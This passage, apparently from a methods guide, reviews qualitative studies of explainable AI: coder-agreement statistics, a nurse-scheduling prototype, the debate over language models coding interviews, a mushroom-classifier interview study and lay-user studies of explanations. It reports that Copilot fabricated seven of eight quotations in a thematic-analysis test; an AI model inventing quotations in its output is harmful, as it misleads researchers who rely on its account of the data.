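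For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and teachers to catalogue what people do with information about an AI system. Mansi and Kim developed the codes together, recoding samples of quotes and revising definitions until no conflicts remained. Mansi then coded all 737 quotes, and Kim recoded 160 of them as a check. They report inter-rater reliability of "83.5% according to Cohen's Kappa".

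Kappa is not a percentage, so the reported 83.5% could mean a kappa of 0.835 or a plain agreement rate. It could be an average over several codes, but it can't be the share of the 160 quotes that the two coders coded identically, because 83.5% of 160 is 133.6, which is not a whole number.

How much this matters depends on what the coders had to decide. If they put each quote into one of the 12 categories of information, and used all 12 equally often, they would agree by chance only about 8% of the time, and a raw agreement rate of 83.5% would give a kappa of 0.82. If they decided yes or no for each code separately, most of the answers would be no, and the same rate could give a kappa as low as that of the rare code above.

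A researcher from the coding reliability school would accept 0.835 as a good result after asking which of the two figures it was. She might add that Kim helped write the definitions, so the result shows agreement between two people who built the codes together, and a newcomer might apply them less consistently. A codebook researcher would care more about the definitions themselves, which the paper prints in an appendix. A reflexive researcher would be more interested in how the team had earlier changed its terms. Participants used "AI system" for everything on the screen, including a "contact us" button, and the team rewrote its terms to match. An agreement score would not have prompted that change, since two computer scientists could have agreed perfectly on the wrong meaning.

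After the check, Mansi and Kim discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus, and the team then recoded all the quotes. The 83.5% figure was therefore measured on an earlier version of the coding than the one used for the published catalogue.

### A codebook that failed its test

The other study is unusual in reporting scores that were too low. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need and suggests changes to the shift plan. Sixteen hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers, thought aloud while using it and wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They then answered questions about their experience.

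Four researchers from human-computer interaction, AI and requirements engineering (the study of what users need from software) developed a codebook from the transcripts. All four then separately coded a reserved set of interviews. Their alpha scores ranged from 0.436 to 0.62, below the threshold of 0.67 they had set. After they revised the codebook and coded again, the scores ranged from 0.420 to 0.546. By the formula above, the coders still disagreed about 45% to 58% as often as chance would predict. The paper doesn't explain whether each range covers different codes, interviews or pairs of coders.

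The team then stopped trying to pass the test. The four researchers discussed their differences in a joint coding session, simplified the codebook, and had at least two people code each remaining interview. They report no later alpha, so it is unclear whether the new codebook worked any better.

Some of the 15 codes in the published codebook overlap, which may be one source of the trouble. The example for "uncertainty communication" is a participant wondering "whether the uncertainty in the forecast is actually of any use to me". The example for "pragmatic quality", which covers usefulness and ease of use, is a nearly identical remark that "it's not much use to me if the programme says that it's uncertain". One careful coder might attach both codes to such an excerpt and another only one, which would lower alpha even though they understood the speaker in the same way.

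Researchers in the coding reliability school would say the team should have tested the simplified codebook on fresh transcripts before using it. Until somebody does, the paper's counts are shaky, including its finding that of 44 excerpts about the display of uncertainty, 23 were negative, 16 neutral and five positive. Codebook researchers would see little wrong with the procedure. They treat a low agreement score as a reason to discuss the coding, which the four researchers did before publishing their definitions for anyone to inspect.

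A reflexive researcher would not have calculated alpha, and wouldn't be surprised that four people from different fields noticed different things. She might worry that simplifying the codebook removed what they disagreed about. She would probably object that "trust" and "domain knowledge" are topics rather than themes. The paper's discussion of an "actionability gap" comes closer to a theme. Even participants who broadly understood the uncertainty display wondered what to do about it.

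The main finding, that people often misread the prototype's display of uncertainty, doesn't depend on the coding. The prototype showed uncertainty as a shaded band around the forecast, with a wider band for a less certain forecast. When asked for the most uncertain day, people often picked the day when the band was highest rather than widest. Scores on the test questions confirm this. With 1 as a perfect score, participants averaged at least 0.94 when naming the days that needed action but between 0.28 and 0.50 when naming the days with the most or least uncertainty. One participant explained a wrong answer by pointing to the peak, which a reader can recognise as a misreading without a codebook.

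The findings on explanations depend more on the coding. Participants saw six suggested changes to the shift plan with a short reason for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. The researchers classed 32 comments about explanations as positive, 13 as neutral and four as negative, and five people reported being more willing to act on the advice. Yet participants accepted almost the same number of suggestions with reasons (4.50 on average) as without (4.44). They also spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan itself when reasons were shown (a median of 64%, compared with 71% without).

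Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons worked like placebic explanations, reassuring people without giving them anything to evaluate. That fits the results, but extra text takes time to read, which alone would reduce the plan's share. Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect on acceptance. If the coding of comments is as unreliable as the early scores suggest, the gap between what people said and what they did may be somewhat smaller than it looks, although at a ratio of 32 to four, it would take many errors to eliminate it.

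### Coding by language models

Language models can now do much of this labelling, which saves time, but researchers disagree sharply about whether they should be used for it. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, describes a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions. Analysing them by hand would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year. An AI system agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time about where pupils were reasoning. In a second project, on 298 reports for United Nations agencies, agreement was 92%.

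Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative analysis, and he reports both results without correcting for chance. If pupils had been reasoning in only 4% of the passages, a program that never found any reasoning would also have scored 96%. His more persuasive evidence comes from a disagreement in which the system counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument and the human analysts had dismissed it. On reflection, the analysts decided that they had been wrong. That is a good reason to use a model as an extra reader, even if overall agreement is mediocre.

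Microsoft's Copilot did badly in an earlier test. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) recounts how critics of the technology gave Copilot five published sets of interviews and asked for a thematic analysis of each. In one set, from 12 parents and 21 practitioners, the original researchers had found ten themes across the two groups, while Copilot produced eight, all about the parents. Copilot fabricated seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

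De Paoli blames the design of the test. The critics put a whole set of interviews and instructions for all six phases into a single prompt, and did little to improve the first result. He recommends small amounts of text, one task at a time, and repeated adjustment until the output is good enough. The Copilot output also dates from September 2024, and later models are far more capable, so the fabrication rate is out of date. But a busy team might well use a model as the critics did. De Paoli's advice also has a risk, because a researcher who adjusts the prompt until the model agrees with her has partly created the agreement. She would need to set aside some transcripts for a final test.

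In December 2025, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues published the best-known objection, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries, including Clarke. They object on principle rather than over accuracy, arguing that reflexive analysis requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", which a language model is not. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice, including the treatment of the workers who filter toxic content for AI companies.

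Several replies appeared within months. De Paoli, borrowing from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, proposes asking whether a machine's analysis comes close enough to a human one and setting aside whether the machine can understand. This won't persuade the signatories, who don't accept closeness to another analysis as a test of quality even when both analysts are human. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) answer them more directly in *Beyond Binary Positions*, arguing that a model can legitimately support reflexive work as long as the researcher stays in close control, as with the software qualitative researchers already use. The comparison is only partly convincing. Ordinary analysis software mostly stores and retrieves the codes a person has assigned, whereas a language model proposes its own codes, and a researcher who reads its suggestions first may find it hard to see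 the transcript any other way.

The signatories have a strong case within their own school, because if the value of an analysis lies in a particular person's considered reading, that person can't delegate it. Their argument is much weaker against a team that wants to apply 15 defined codes consistently to 300 transcripts. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, oppose that use too, because AI companies document their models poorly and the models produce incorrect outputs. Researchers can test for errors, but poor documentation is harder to deal with, since a company may change a model between the first transcript and the last. Running a downloadable model on the team's own computer prevents such changes and avoids sending applicants' financial details to an outside company. De Paoli mentions one group that analysed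 sensitive data in this way.

A bank that used a model to code interviews would need people to code a sample separately and calculate kappa for each code, since an overall figure can hide a rare code that the model never gets right. The bank should also search the transcripts for every quotation, which takes seconds and would have exposed all seven quotations that Copilot invented. Someone should read some of the passages that the model left uncoded. Asking the model why it chose a code is a weaker check, because its answer is another explanation that may not match what produced the output.

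### What a write-up has to report

Readers who can't see the transcripts depend on the methods section, so it needs to do more than name the method and cite the 2006 paper. Braun and Clarke reviewed 31 papers in a health journal that cited their work, and found that 22 cited only that first paper. Some claimed to follow its approach but described something else. A write-up should therefore name the school of thematic analysis it follows and explain any mixing of procedures from different schools. A paper that calls its themes interpretations but uses a kappa to show they are accurate needs to explain how the two are compatible.

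Johs and colleagues found that many papers left out details of their interviews. They ask researchers to report these details, and also to explain how they identified their themes, how the themes changed during coding, and how the coding relates to the research question. Journals often enforce such requirements with a checklist, and COREQ is the most influential. *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine* argues that COREQ and similar checklists do not support good reporting of reflexive work, and offers separate guidelines to replace them.

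If a paper reports agreement between coders, readers need the name of the statistic, the number of coders and passages, and a score for each code. They also need to know whether the coders wrote the codebook together, and whether they calculated the score before or after discussing their differences. If a language model did any of the coding, the paper should give the model's version, the prompts and the results of the human check.

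None of this takes much space. For the six refused applicants, the researchers could write:

> We interviewed six refused applicants with a flexible guide (see appendix). Only one of the two researchers helped design the chart. We used reflexive thematic analysis, coded inductively, and did not measure coder agreement. We dropped one early theme, "Confusing numbers", because its two passages had little in common. We rewrote our second theme because Farid's account did not fit it. Ella showed no interest in answering the bank, and David's only question was based on a misreading. We did not use a language model.

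## A full example: 39 people read explanations of a mushroom classifier

In early 2024, Bobek and colleagues at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków interviewed 39 people about a classifier that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Computer scientists built the model and its explanations, and information scientists ran the interviews. The team expected people to learn something about the model from the explanations, but not enough to fully understand its output. They also expected people's backgrounds to affect how much they learned. They chose mushrooms partly because Poles pick a lot of them, so most participants would know a little about them and some would know a great deal.

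The main results are in a 2024 preprint. A second paper by the same team, published in *Scientific Data* in 2025, gives more detail on the slides and the procedure (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms*).

### Mushrooms that nobody picked

The model learned from a public dataset of 61,069 mushrooms of 173 species, described by 20 features such as cap diameter, stem colour and season. All of the mushrooms are hypothetical, with 353 for each species, according to the dataset's own page, *Secondary Mushroom Dataset* (Wagner, Heider and Hattab, 2023), but Bobek and colleagues call them specimens and state that some are real observations.

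Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021), in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks*, explain how they made the simulated mushrooms. A program extracted the features of each species from a field guide. For the fly agaric, for example, the guide lists a cap 10 to 20 centimetres wide that is convex or flat, and both shiny and grooved. For each of 353 simulated fly agarics, the program then drew a random width from that range and picked one value from each list. Each simulated cap is therefore either shiny or grooved, although a real one can be both. The program also left out most links between features, such as the tendency of caps to flatten and dry out with age. Smell is missing because the guide did not describe it consistently enough.

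The Kraków team trained XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on a random 70% of these entries. The model classified 99.97% of the remaining entries correctly. This accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the test entries were random draws from the same 173 descriptions as the training entries. Each species had 353 entries, of which about 247 would have been in the training set and 106 in the test set. Wagner and colleagues had already got a perfect score on the data with a different type of model.

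The model may also have learned from gaps in the book. If the guide does not mention a species' gill spacing, all 353 entries for that species lack a value. The Kraków team coded these missing values as a separate category, so "missing" could help identify the species. An explanation that cited such a gap would be faithful to the model but would not help someone picking mushrooms in a forest.

### Fourteen slides

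Participants saw the explanations as a fixed set of 14 slides in Polish, followed by a black slide that marked the end.

| Type of explanation | What the slides showed |
|---|---|
| Statistics | Averages, histograms, box plots and bar charts of the features |
| SHAP, all mushrooms | A "swarm plot" of how high and low values of each feature affected the output |
| SHAP, one mushroom | A "waterfall" chart leading from the average output to the output for that mushroom |
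| LIME | Average influence of each feature, with red for poisonous and blue for edible |
| Anchors | One rule for "edible" and one for "poisonous" |
| Counterfactual | A poisonous mushroom's features, and the changes that would have made the output "edible" |

Some of the text on the slides was misleading. In a SHAP chart, zero means no effect, and a point far to the left matters as much as one equally far to the right. Bobek and colleagues write that the swarm plot's legend presented zero as the boundary between features of significant and minor importance. The labels "High" and "Low" stayed in English because they could not be translated in the software. The counterfactual slide described the changed values as data that the AI model had altered or supplemented, but a separate program had changed them to see how the model would respond.

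A participant who misunderstood one of these slides may have read it exactly as written. The results are therefore evidence about these slides, and only indirectly about SHAP or counterfactuals in general.

Unlike Anna's counterfactual, the mushroom one also gives people nothing they can act on, because nobody can make a poisonous mushroom edible by giving it a different stem. It can still help someone understand the model.

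### Three groups and three tasks

About 150 people filled in a survey about their knowledge of mushrooms and charts, and the team chose 39 of them. Eight were students with training in computing and data analysis. Another 18 studied subjects such as psychology, journalism and cultural studies. This group was larger because the team was especially interested in people who don't work with data.

The other 13 were domain experts. They included a couple who produce mushroom cultures for growers, a doctoral student in mycology, moderators of large identification groups on social media and two people with streaming channels about fungi. Most held an official Polish certificate in identifying mushrooms. An expert on mushrooms can still be a lay user of a classifier, and these experts varied widely in how well they could read charts.

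All participants thought aloud while looking at the slides. To show them how, the interviewer first played a recording of somebody thinking aloud about an unrelated website. The current question stayed in view on a sheet of paper. If a participant fell silent, the interviewer asked something neutral, such as "What are you currently looking at?"

In the first task, participants answered 17 questions about the slides, then classified three new mushrooms, two of them edible, and said how certain they were. In the second, they put the slides in the order they found most useful, moved unhelpful ones behind the black slide and suggested additions. The third was an open question about what would make the material more useful to them. The experts took part by video call and did not classify the mushrooms or rearrange the slides.

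Participants also filled in a short questionnaire, where they rated how difficult, attractive, comprehensible and interesting the explanations were on five-point scales. It also asked them to name charts they had found easier or harder than the explanations, an idea adapted from market research.

For the thematic analysis, two researchers first generated codes independently. Three coders then worked from a shared codebook and agreed on changes to it as they coded. Bobek and colleagues call the analysis reflexive, but much of their results section compares how often codes occurred in each group, and they report no measure of agreement between coders to support those counts.

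### Students who could read the charts but not use them

On the questionnaire, the students without technical training rated the slides rather legible, but also rather difficult to interpret and rather incomprehensible. They could make out the words and colours but didn't know what the charts meant. The students with data skills found the slides rather understandable, though still moderately or rather difficult. Most people in all three groups said these were the hardest data visualisations they had seen. The few harder ones they named came from fields such as medicine, physics and advanced statistics.

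In the interviews, students in both groups tried to work out what the bars and dots in the charts meant, but few asked where the data came from or whether the patterns would hold for real mushrooms. Only a handful wondered if it would be safe to use the clues on the slides when picking mushrooms.

Participants' trust in the model varied widely. Some students who claimed to know a lot about mushrooms were willing to set that knowledge aside and follow the AI. Some believed that competent experts had helped compile the data, while others suspected that ChatGPT had made it up. In fact, a computer program other than ChatGPT had generated every entry.

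Many of the students' suggestions were practical, such as adding titles, legends, stronger colour contrast and an explanation of how each type of chart works. Most of their requests for extra material concerned box plots and histograms, which are ordinary statistical charts. A team that simplified only the SHAP and LIME slides would have missed much of what students found hard.

### Experts who judged the data instead

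All 13 experts pointed out that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species. A mycologist identifies the species first and then knows whether it is edible, whereas the classifier predicts "edible" or "poisonous" directly from features such as cap width and stem colour. When a chart contradicted what the experts knew, they tended to stop interpreting it and criticise the data.

Sometimes the experts talked about the biology of fungi instead of interpreting the slide, which the team coded as "omission". Some could not read the chart and seemed to make up for it by showing what they did know. Others refused to interpret it because they thought the data could not identify a species. A clearer chart might help the first group but would not help the second, who wanted better data.

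The code "AI hypotheses" appeared for ten of the 13 experts (77%). It covers their guesses about how the model had assigned mushrooms to species and how more suitable data would improve it. But the model never assigned a mushroom to a species. These experts seem to have assumed that the model worked the way they do, a misunderstanding that one sentence on the slides could have prevented.

The main question was what the experts learned from each visualisation about distinguishing edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones, which may have encouraged them to talk about biology. A mycologist who replied that nobody can do that without knowing the species gave a sound answer, but the team might have coded it as an omission. To find out whether she understood the model, the interviewer needed to ask about the model itself, for instance what it would output if the same mushroom had a shorter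 stem.

### The rules that nobody discarded

None of the students moved the Anchors slides behind the black one. Most left them at the end of the presentation, where the team had put them. Bobek and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the rules made an effective summary, but students may also have left the slides there because it took no effort. Four students from the social sciences and humanities provide better evidence, because they moved the rules to the middle and explained why. They found the rules readable and useful for seeing how the AI classified mushrooms, and they wanted the audience to reach that point sooner.

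The rules may also have had an advantage because they came last, after students had spent a long time with the features. Everyone first saw the explanations in the same order, so the study cannot separate the appeal of the rules from the effect of practice.

Readers could easily take this rule as advice for picking mushrooms, which is a serious problem. According to the slide, if a mushroom met all the listed conditions, the AI would predict "edible" with 97.2% certainty. This describes the model's output, but a reader could mistake it for the chance that the mushroom is safe to eat. Even in the simulated data, the model would label about 28 in every 1,000 mushrooms that fit the rule as poisonous. Wagner and colleagues note that many field guides warn against judging edibility by simple rules.

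Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found in *Comprehension is a double-edged sword* that people were more likely to misinterpret explanations that were easy to understand, and were overconfident when they did. So the popularity of Anchors among the students is not enough to recommend it. Bobek and colleagues do not report whether students read the rule as foraging advice. An interviewer could have found out by asking, "Would you eat a mushroom that fits this rule?"

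### Whether Peirce's triangle helps

Bobek and colleagues interpret their findings using a theory of signs from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In this theory, a sign involves a representamen (the form it takes), an object (what it stands for) and an interpretant (the understanding it produces). On a bottle of poison, the drawing of a skull is the representamen, the poison is the object, and a reader's realisation that the contents are dangerous is the interpretant.

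In the mushroom study, the representamen is a chart, the object is a mushroom and the interpretant is what the participant understands. By the team's definition, people comprehend an explanation if they can decipher the chart, trace it back through the model and the data to the mushrooms, and combine all this into one mental picture. Students kept going back and forth between the chart and their interpretation of it, and never connected it to the mushrooms. Experts related the chart directly to real mushrooms without trying to understand how the model produced the results.

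The definition is useful because it divides comprehension into steps that researchers can test separately. An interviewer could ask what a bar in the waterfall chart means, how the model arrived at it, and whether the same would be true of a mushroom in the woods. But an interviewer could think of these questions without Peirce, and the team's use of his terms is somewhat confusing. They use "representamen" for the model's output in one place and for the explanation of that output in another, and anyone checking whether an explanation is faithful has to distinguish the two.

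The triangle also fits the experts badly. Ten of the 13 speculated about how the model worked, so it is wrong to say that they did not try to understand it. It is simpler and more accurate to say that they tried, wrongly assumed that it identified species, and concluded that its data were inadequate. The team faults the students for failing to connect the data with real mushrooms, but the data were randomly generated from descriptions in a field guide.

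### Comparing groups by counting codes

The comparisons between groups are the weakest part of the study. The data group had only eight students, so each accounts for 12.5 percentage points, and one talkative or confused student can change the result. Bobek and colleagues report saturation in all three groups, but a lack of new codes would not make the frequencies precise.

A code's frequency also shows how much people talked about a subject, which may have little to do with their opinion of it. Passages about comprehensibility and passages about unreadability were both more common among the students with data skills than among the other students. The first group may just have had more to say about charts. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that their counts indicate what preoccupied a participant, but readers could easily mistake the counts for ratings.

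The material also differed between the groups. The team coded 13 transcripts from experts, 27 from students and 26 sets of notes that interviewers wrote after the student sessions. There were only 26 students, and neither paper explains the extra transcript. If the totals include the notes, the students' figures, unlike the experts', partly reflect what the interviewers found memorable.

The team added some codes to the codebook only for the experts, because the experts talked about such different things. "Omission" seems to have been one of these codes, which would explain why omissions turned up only among experts. A student who dodged a question about a box plot by describing mushroom trips with a grandparent would have been doing much the same thing, but the coders may have had no code for it.

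The interview settings also differed. University teachers interviewed the students in an office or a laboratory, while the experts joined by video. Bobek and colleagues warn that the teacher-student relationship may have biased what students said about trusting the AI. The experts were under no such pressure, so their harsher judgement may be partly due to the setting as well as their knowledge. Under faculty rules, the team decided for itself whether the study needed an ethics review. It concluded that no review was needed, partly because the study was evaluating the slides and not the people.

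### Would a questionnaire have been enough?

Bobek and colleagues conclude that their methods gave insights that "would be difficult to achieve otherwise" into how useful explanations are to non-technical people. They could not test this directly because they did not run a second evaluation without interviews. We can still ask which part of the study produced each finding.

| Finding | Where it came from | Could a study without interviews have found it? |
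|---|---|---|
| Non-technical students found the slides legible but incomprehensible | Questionnaire | Yes |
| No student discarded Anchors | Rearranging the slides | Yes, with an online sorting task |
| Students rarely connected the charts with real mushrooms | Interviews | Partly, if somebody had thought to ask |
| Edibility depends on the species | Interviews | Yes, by consulting one mycologist |
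| Experts replaced interpretation with biology, for two different reasons | Interviews | Probably not from ratings or test scores |

The claim is too broad, because the two findings that are easiest to summarise did not depend on interviews. Wagner and colleagues had also made much of the same complaint as the experts in 2021, three years before the interviews. They wrote that many species are very similar, that "a binary classification cannot be reliable", and that trained mycologists should check the data.

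The experts' behaviour supports the claim much better. On the questionnaire, they rated the slides as rather understandable and moderately difficult, about the same as the students with data skills did. A researcher with only those ratings would have concluded that the slides worked reasonably well for experts. But in the interviews, the team coded all 13 experts as overwhelmed, and some did not interpret the slides at all. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can feel overwhelmed by one slide and still give the whole set a fair rating. However, the ratings did not show that experts were rejecting the data behind the charts.

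A written test would have recorded wrong or missing answers, but it would not have shown whether an expert could not read a chart or refused to. A text box asking for reasons might have shown this. A fair test of the claim would give the same slides to similar people online, with ratings, scored questions and a text box, and have separate analysts list the problems each version revealed.

Larger experiments have tested how explanations affect people's decisions about mushrooms, which the Kraków study cannot show. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt with an AI assistant, and the researchers varied whether they got explanations and whether they got some education beforehand. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* compared three types of explanation for AI advice about mushrooms among 501 people. Examples of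 similar mushrooms improved people's decisions the most, although the effects varied by mushroom. Explanations seemed to help particularly when they gave people a reason to doubt the AI and the AI was wrong.

In the Kraków study, every participant saw every type of explanation and no one went without, so the study can't show whether any of them led to better decisions. The interviews suggest some reasons why an explanation might fail, but most of the explanations on the slides were different from those used in the two experiments, so we can't assume that these reasons explain the experimental results.

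### What others can check

The team has published its data as *XAI-FUNGI*, sharing more than interview studies usually do. The files include the slides, the codebook and the anonymised transcripts, which are marked to show the slide and question each passage belongs to. They also include counts of each code for each participant, every change students made to the slide order, and the students' answers to the three classification problems, along with how certain they were.

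Neither the 2024 preprint nor the data paper reports how many of those answers were right. This is surprising, because classifying mushrooms was the only task in which students had to apply what they had learned. Anyone can download the file and count the correct answers. The 26 students could have given up to 78 answers, of which random guessing would get about 39 right. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points. There were only three mushrooms, so an unusually easy one would raise the total considerably. A good score would also not prove that the slides helped, since no group tried the problems without them.

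The type of error matters more than the number of errors. A student who called all three mushrooms poisonous would get two wrong, but neither mistake would lead anyone to eat a poisonous mushroom. The students' recorded certainty would show whether confident students were right more often, which matters because some said they would trust the AI over their own knowledge.

Researchers who read Polish or use a translation could also recode the transcripts with one codebook for all three groups. They could look for omissions among the students and count how many experts could not read a chart and how many refused to. They could not fully check the original coding or calculate a kappa against it, because the published file gives only totals per participant and type of explanation and does not mark the coded passages.

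The data set's page links to the data paper and a 2025 article in the International Journal of Human-Computer Studies. No outside team appears to have published a recount of the answers or a new coding of the transcripts.

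## What people without technical training make of explanations

In the mushroom study, people read explanations from slides and did not pick any mushrooms. Other researchers have interviewed lay users about heating, credit, birds, jaundice and chatbots. Some gave people a working explanation of a working model. Others showed a mock-up or asked people what they would like, which is much weaker evidence that an explanation is useful.

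### Asking for detail and leaving it unopened

For *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023) held five focus groups with 30 people aged 19 to 35, mostly students. They showed each group mock recommendations for a product, a place to stay and a film, and asked what information people would like to see with each recommendation. The participants wanted non-technical explanations tailored to them, with further detail on demand. They also wanted to know what the service did with their personal data. But the facilitator worded the question as though people wanted some information, and the participants did not have to give anything up to ask for it.

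McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, found out what happens when people actually have detail on demand. In early 2023 they installed a smart radiator valve in ten homes in London and south-west England, where 18 adults used it for seven weeks with an app called Squid. The app lowered the heating when energy was expensive, using a model simple enough to show in full. It started from this formula, with the temperature in degrees Celsius and the price in pence per kilowatt-hour:

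target temperature = 22 − 0.245 × price

The valve's target temperature, after rounding, was 19.5 degrees at a price of 10 pence and 13.5 degrees at 35 pence. Whenever someone changed the temperature by hand, the model adjusted its two numbers to match that person's preferences. The researchers drew their charts directly from this model, so the explanations were unlikely to misrepresent it.

One page of the app had a line chart of temperature against price and a gauge of the household's "price sensitivity". A link labelled "Want to know more about this profile?" opened four more detailed charts. Participants mostly used the parts of the app that let them change something. After the first few weeks, they ranked six parts from most used (6) to least used (1). The control panel got a 6 in all 13 rankings, while the detailed charts averaged 1.46.

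Several participants wanted no explanation at all. One, whom the researchers call Kevin, did not want to know how the algorithm worked as long as he was comfortable. Another thought four graphs were too many for one radiator. A third compared the app to his robot vacuum cleaner, which he was satisfied with because it filled its bin.

One participant, Theo, suggested offering a broad summary for everyone and the specifics for anyone who wanted them. The app already did this by linking to a fuller version of the line chart, but nobody noticed that the two were the same chart. Two others suggested a video tutorial. The researchers had emailed everyone four short videos, but several people never watched them. The focus groups were probably sincere in asking for detail on demand, but such requests do not reliably predict what people will open.

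The study may not have been a fair test of the charts. The households saw 2019 prices that they never paid, so they had little reason to study how the model responded to price. The rankings also rely on memory, because the researchers accidentally contaminated the log of page visits. However, all but one of the participants had been through higher education and all felt confident with technology, which should have made the charts easier for them than for most people.

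For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. On a survey listing questions people might have about the AI, most participants said they either knew or were curious about the answer to every question. But when interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten said they would not go far out of their way. One participant preferred not to know, saying, "No, I don't want to ruin the mystique."

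Participants give a mock-up their full attention in an interview, but at home they glance at an app while doing something else. A mock-up is also as tidy and accurate as its designer makes it. Interviews about imagined explanations are still a good way to learn what questions people have before anyone builds a working version.

### Reading more into a chart than it contains

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The researchers had trained a neural network on public credit data, and it gave an applicant called Alex a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. Participants saw three real explanations of that score, one at a time: first a SHAP chart, then a counterfactual, and finally a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how Alex's score would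 change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

After each explanation, the interviewer asked the same four questions: which three facts affected the score most, whether a particular fact raised or lowered it, whether increasing that fact would raise or lower the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the explanations contains the answers to all four.

Participants generally understood what the explanations showed. All nine could rank the facts on the SHAP chart, and all understood that Alex would have to make the counterfactual's changes together. But when an explanation didn't contain an answer, they rarely noticed and worked one out from their own assumptions.

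| Explanation | What people took from it without good grounds | People, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Whether increasing a fact would raise the score | 4 |
| SHAP chart | What Alex should change | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which facts mattered most to the current score | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a fact had raised or lowered the score | 4 |
| ICE curves | Which facts mattered most to the current score | 9 |
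| ICE curves | Whether a fact had raised or lowered the score | 6 |
| ICE curves | How the model would treat other applicants | 9 |

One participant reasoned that three facts had counted against Alex, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". By that logic, the entry "other debts: −6" on Anna's chart would mean she should borrow more. Anna knows enough about loans to reject that, but she could not rely on such knowledge with an unfamiliar feature. A counterfactual can also mislead her. If the bank tells her that 300 more in monthly income would have been enough, she may conclude that only her income mattered and never learn that the late payment counted against her almost as much.

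Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people need to know the details an explanation leaves out to tell what they can infer from it. The interviews may exaggerate the problem, because the questions implied that each explanation contained the answer. But when the researchers later offered "cannot tell from this explanation" as an option in an online test, most people still chose another answer.

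More information did not reliably correct the nine participants' misunderstandings. When they saw all three explanations side by side, they tended to stick with a favourite. One person had judged from the ICE curves which facts mattered most, found that the SHAP chart matched, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. Participants then questioned a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. One of them read about SHAP and still believed that the facts in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had supplied a better source but had not explained what was wrong with the earlier reading.

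The researchers then built a second chatbot, the Navigator, which the nine interviewees never used. It checks whether the explanation on the screen contains what the person is asking for. If it doesn't, the Navigator tells them why and shows an explanation that does. For example, if someone looking at an ICE curve asks which fact matters most, the Navigator tells them that the curve only shows the effect of changing one fact, then shows them a SHAP chart.

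In the online test, 316 people saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. Some had only the explanation and a short note, some had a chatbot that pointed out what was missing but did not supply it, and some had the full Navigator. They then answered ten questions, without any chatbot, about two new applicants. For six questions, the right answer was that they could not tell.

| Questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Chatbot points out what is missing | Full Navigator |
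|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answer on the chart | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| SHAP, answer not on the chart | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| ICE, answer not on the curves | 16% | 34% | 61% |

People also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. The Navigator seems to have taught them something about how to read the charts. But the researchers required everyone with a chatbot to ask at least ten questions, and the averages were only 11 and 12. At home, Anna might not ask any. The online test also had no group with the ordinary chatbot, so the only evidence that the Navigator works better comes from comparing the test with the nine interviews.

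When a chatbot told people what the SHAP chart left out, without giving them the missing information, they understood the chart better than people who had no chatbot. But they rated the chart as less detailed.

Community health workers in rural India had a more basic difficulty understanding what the picture represented. For *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 of them in Uttar Pradesh. All were women, with an average of 14 years in the job, and 28 had no education beyond high school. Each photographed a doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. A mock app with no model behind it reported moderate or severe jaundice, a result the researchers had chosen in advance. The app then showed simplified LIME and SHAP pictures in which yellow marked the parts of the body that had supposedly mattered most to the prediction.

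The workers thought the yellow areas showed where the baby had jaundice. Only one of the 35 could use the colour bar key effectively. One worker thought "95% confidence" was a body temperature until she got to the labels for 3% and 2%. Some thought that three images of the same baby, one for each possible severity, showed the illness progressing. The researchers tried pink instead of yellow, then removed the colour and added a sentence saying which parts had contributed more to the prediction. A few workers then began to interpret the images as intended, some of them with help, but most still saw symptoms.

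Their reading was more reasonable than the paper suggests. No model produced the picture. The researchers chose which parts to highlight using Kramer's rule, a medical table that links the severity of jaundice to where the skin looks yellow, so the picture really was a map of symptoms. The confusion would be more dangerous with a real model, which might respond to a shadow on the baby's chest. A worker who takes every highlighted area for diseased skin would then think the chest showed jaundice and miss the model's mistake.

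Better-educated users also misread charts that showed uncertainty. Two of the heating users thought a shaded band around the line chart showed their "comfort zone" or a safety margin, but it showed the model's uncertainty about their preferences. The hospital staff who tested the nurse-scheduling prototype had similar trouble with its shaded band.

### Information that people can act on

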